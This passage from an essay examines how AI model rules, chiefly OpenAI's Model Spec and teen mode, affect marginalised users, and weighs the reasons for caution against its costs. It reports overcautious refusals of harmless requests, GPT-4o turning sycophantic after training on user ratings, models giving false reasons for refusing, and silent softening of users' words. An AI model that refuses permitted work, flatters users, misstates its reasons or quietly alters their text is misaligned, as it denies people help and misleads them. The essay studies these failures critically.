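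Some adults will also come under the teen rules. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that ChatGPT automatically places users in the teen version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. In December 2025, OpenAI said it would also default to the teen version when it was not confident of someone's age. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) reports that adults who think they were placed in the teen version by mistake can verify their age and ask ChatGPT to remove the protections.

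Even an accurate system could misclassify many people. Suppose that 10% of users are under 18, and that the system puts 95% of them and 5% of adults in the teen version. Out of every 1,000 users, 95 teenagers and 45 adults would get the teen version, so about a third of the people using it would be adults. Most of them could easily correct the error. But if verification required an identity document, a trans woman whose passport still has her old name might prefer to put up with the restrictions.

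OpenAI has begun to publish tests of how its models handle difficult conversations with teenagers, including those about self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. To show whether the rules make ChatGPT too cautious, OpenAI would also need to publish how often the teen version answers harmless questions about sexual orientation and how it responds when a teenager reports abuse.

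### How closely models follow the rules

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. It usually writes rules that it hopes its models will follow within about three months, and training can lag behind the rules, miss unusual cases or accidentally teach the models the wrong behaviour.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against rules from their developers and from other companies. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 test prompts for each of 118 rules, and language models judged whether the answers complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with Anthropic's rules 84% of the time, GPT-4.1 with OpenAI's 74%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash with Google's 64%. (The paper's introduction gives 79% for GPT-4.1.) These figures can't be used to rank the models, because each company's rules are different, and Google's came from a 2022 paper about Sparrow, an earlier chatbot.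 The researchers also chose prompts to produce a mixture of compliant and non-compliant answers, so the models probably broke their rules less often in ordinary use.

Such scores can also become outdated, as the results for refusals show. At the time, OpenAI wanted most refusals to be one short sentence, without preaching. GPT models did well on this rule because their refusals were brief, while Claude models did badly because theirs were long and included comments that could seem judgmental. But in September 2025, OpenAI replaced short refusals with what it calls safe completion, according to its *Model Release Notes*. ChatGPT is now meant to explain what it can't do and offer what help it can. A longer refusal that lost marks in *SpecEval* might therefore be closer to what OpenAI wants today, provided it doesn't lecture the user.

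The tested models are now old. In March 2026, OpenAI released its own tests of compliance with the Model Spec and reported broad improvement over time, though older models scored slightly lower partly because OpenAI judged them by newer rules. These tests use few examples to cover as many rules as possible, so they are useful for finding rules that a model ignores but unlikely to show whether it follows a rule less reliably for one group than for another.

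### Why developers are cautious

State attorneys general and families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide. CyberGuy's *ChatGPT adds parental controls for teens* describes how the company responded to one such lawsuit, over a teenager's death, and to a Federal Trade Commission inquiry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "we prioritize safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens". The American Psychological Association, which reviewed a draft of the teen rules, encourages developers to be more protective of younger users.

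Developers also have their own interests to protect, and one of the Model Spec's stated goals is to shield OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. This gives OpenAI a reason to worry more about harmful answers than useless ones, since a parent can sue over a dangerous reply but a user who gets a vague one will probably just close the window. It doesn't make the rules wrong, because a company may be sued for the very reason that its product hurt someone.

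The strongest argument for caution is that an assistant seldom knows who is asking or what they will do next. Suppose a full answer would endanger 1 in 1,000 of the people who make a certain request, and refusing would protect that person. Refusing everyone is then justified if the harm to that one person is more than 999 times as bad as the average loss to each of the others. Refusal easily meets this condition when someone asks for painless ways to die. It almost certainly doesn't when someone asks for help describing an assault, because the answer poses little danger and a refusal may hurt the user a great deal.

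Making an assistant more agreeable can also be dangerous. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o with a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model became sycophantic. A user with delusions may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that confirms them, and a woman who wants to hear that her boyfriend's jealousy is her fault may well do the same when the model agrees.

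Caution also protects some of the people it inconveniences. The Model Spec gives the example of a user who taunts a boy at school for being gay and wants ideas for new taunts, which ChatGPT should refuse to provide. The boy may also turn to ChatGPT to talk about what the bully called him. Removing every restriction on anti-gay language would help the bully as well as the boy. OpenAI tries to separate the two uses by forbidding the model to write abuse but allowing it to discuss abuse.

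### Political pressure on default framing

Governments and campaigners also try to influence the explanations that assistants give by default. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Its opening section describes several concepts, including unconscious bias, intersectionality, systemic racism and "transgenderism", as part of an ideology that distorts AI. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance telling agencies to write the neutrality principles into contracts and to ask suppliers for documents such as usage policies and model cards.

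The order allows an assistant to explain systemic racism to someone who asks, and it doesn't regulate what companies offer to the public. But a company that sells to the government has a reason to make its models less likely to mention such concepts unprompted, and it may use the same models in its consumer products. Suppose a Black employee asks an assistant why she keeps missing promotions when her managers all seem friendly. She may never have heard that an institution's ordinary rules can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, in which case she wouldn't know to ask about it unless the assistant brought it up.

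Supporters of the order could reply that these concepts involve disputed claims about society, which an assistant with hundreds of millions of users shouldn't teach as fact. That is a good reason not to tell the employee that systemic racism is the cause, but the assistant could still mention it as one possible cause, along with bad luck or a prejudiced manager, and explain how she might tell them apart.

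LGBTQ campaigners press developers from the other side. In October 2026, for example, QueerAF drew attention to how often assistants discuss trans people in terms of law and medicine. A developer could respond by giving more prominence to trans people's own accounts of their lives, but people who agree with the order's use of "transgenderism" would probably regard that as bias, so no default will satisfy both sides.

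OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* encourages thoughtful replies to culturally sensitive questions without promoting an agenda. Objectivity is a user-level default, so users can explicitly ask for a one-sided account. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to use neutral rather than loaded terms on contested political subjects. But neutrality is harder with words than with opinions, because new concepts often come from activists. In 1975, "sexual harassment" was an activists' phrase, and an assistant that avoided such phrases might have left Carmita Wood with only "personal reasons" to explain why she had quit her job.

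### What developers could change

Instead of simply refusing, a model could explain what it won't do and help with the rest, as OpenAI has begun to do with safe completion. An explanation lets a user rephrase her request or look elsewhere, and partial help is usually better than none. However, it may also show a malicious user how to get round the rule, and models sometimes give false reasons for refusing, as they did when the Oversight Board asked for political flyers. Explaining refusals also doesn't help users who never notice that a model has changed their words. OpenAI already requires its models to tell users when local law has made them omit something, and what type of information they omitted. It could extend this rule to editing, so that ChatGPT would mention that it had replaced "rapes" with a milder word and offer to change it back.

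**Asking about context.** OpenAI forbids its models to ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. In its example, someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a one-metre radius, and ChatGPT should do the calculation without asking whether the user plans to build one. The rule is sensible because dishonest users can lie, and honest ones would have to justify themselves to get help, which is the kind of gatekeeping Clanchy objects to. But a question can improve an answer. ChatGPT could ask the woman writing to her housing officer whether she wants to keep her exact words, or ask a teenager which adults he trusts. The main risk is that too many questions will drive away someone who found it hard to write even one message.

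**Adult settings.** In October 2025, OpenAI was exploring ways to let adults generate erotica and gore in suitable contexts. Such a setting could help a gay man who wants to write frankly about his sex life. It would depend on age checks, but teenagers might get past them and some adults would not want to prove who they are. It also wouldn't affect root-level rules, so it wouldn't help the survivor with a detailed statement about her childhood, and it probably wouldn't help the man with the wedding speech.

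**Community review.** OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey that asked more than 1,000 people around the world how OpenAI's models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed some rules where they disagreed. A survey like this can reveal rules that most people dislike, but it is badly suited to finding rules that burden a small group. If 1% of respondents were trans, only about ten trans people would have taken part, and the other 990 would decide the majority view.

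Developers could instead recruit people from the groups most affected, such as survivors of abuse or speakers of African American Language, and pay them to write test requests and judge the replies. Developers could also train models on these requests to weaken refusal triggers. Clearer instructions for raters might also help, since reworded guidelines made people less likely to flag accounts of racism. The recruits would sometimes disagree, as gay men do about the f-slur, and the most active campaigners might not speak for the rest of their group. Developers would therefore do better to collect examples of requests that deserve help than to ask a committee to approve a list of words.
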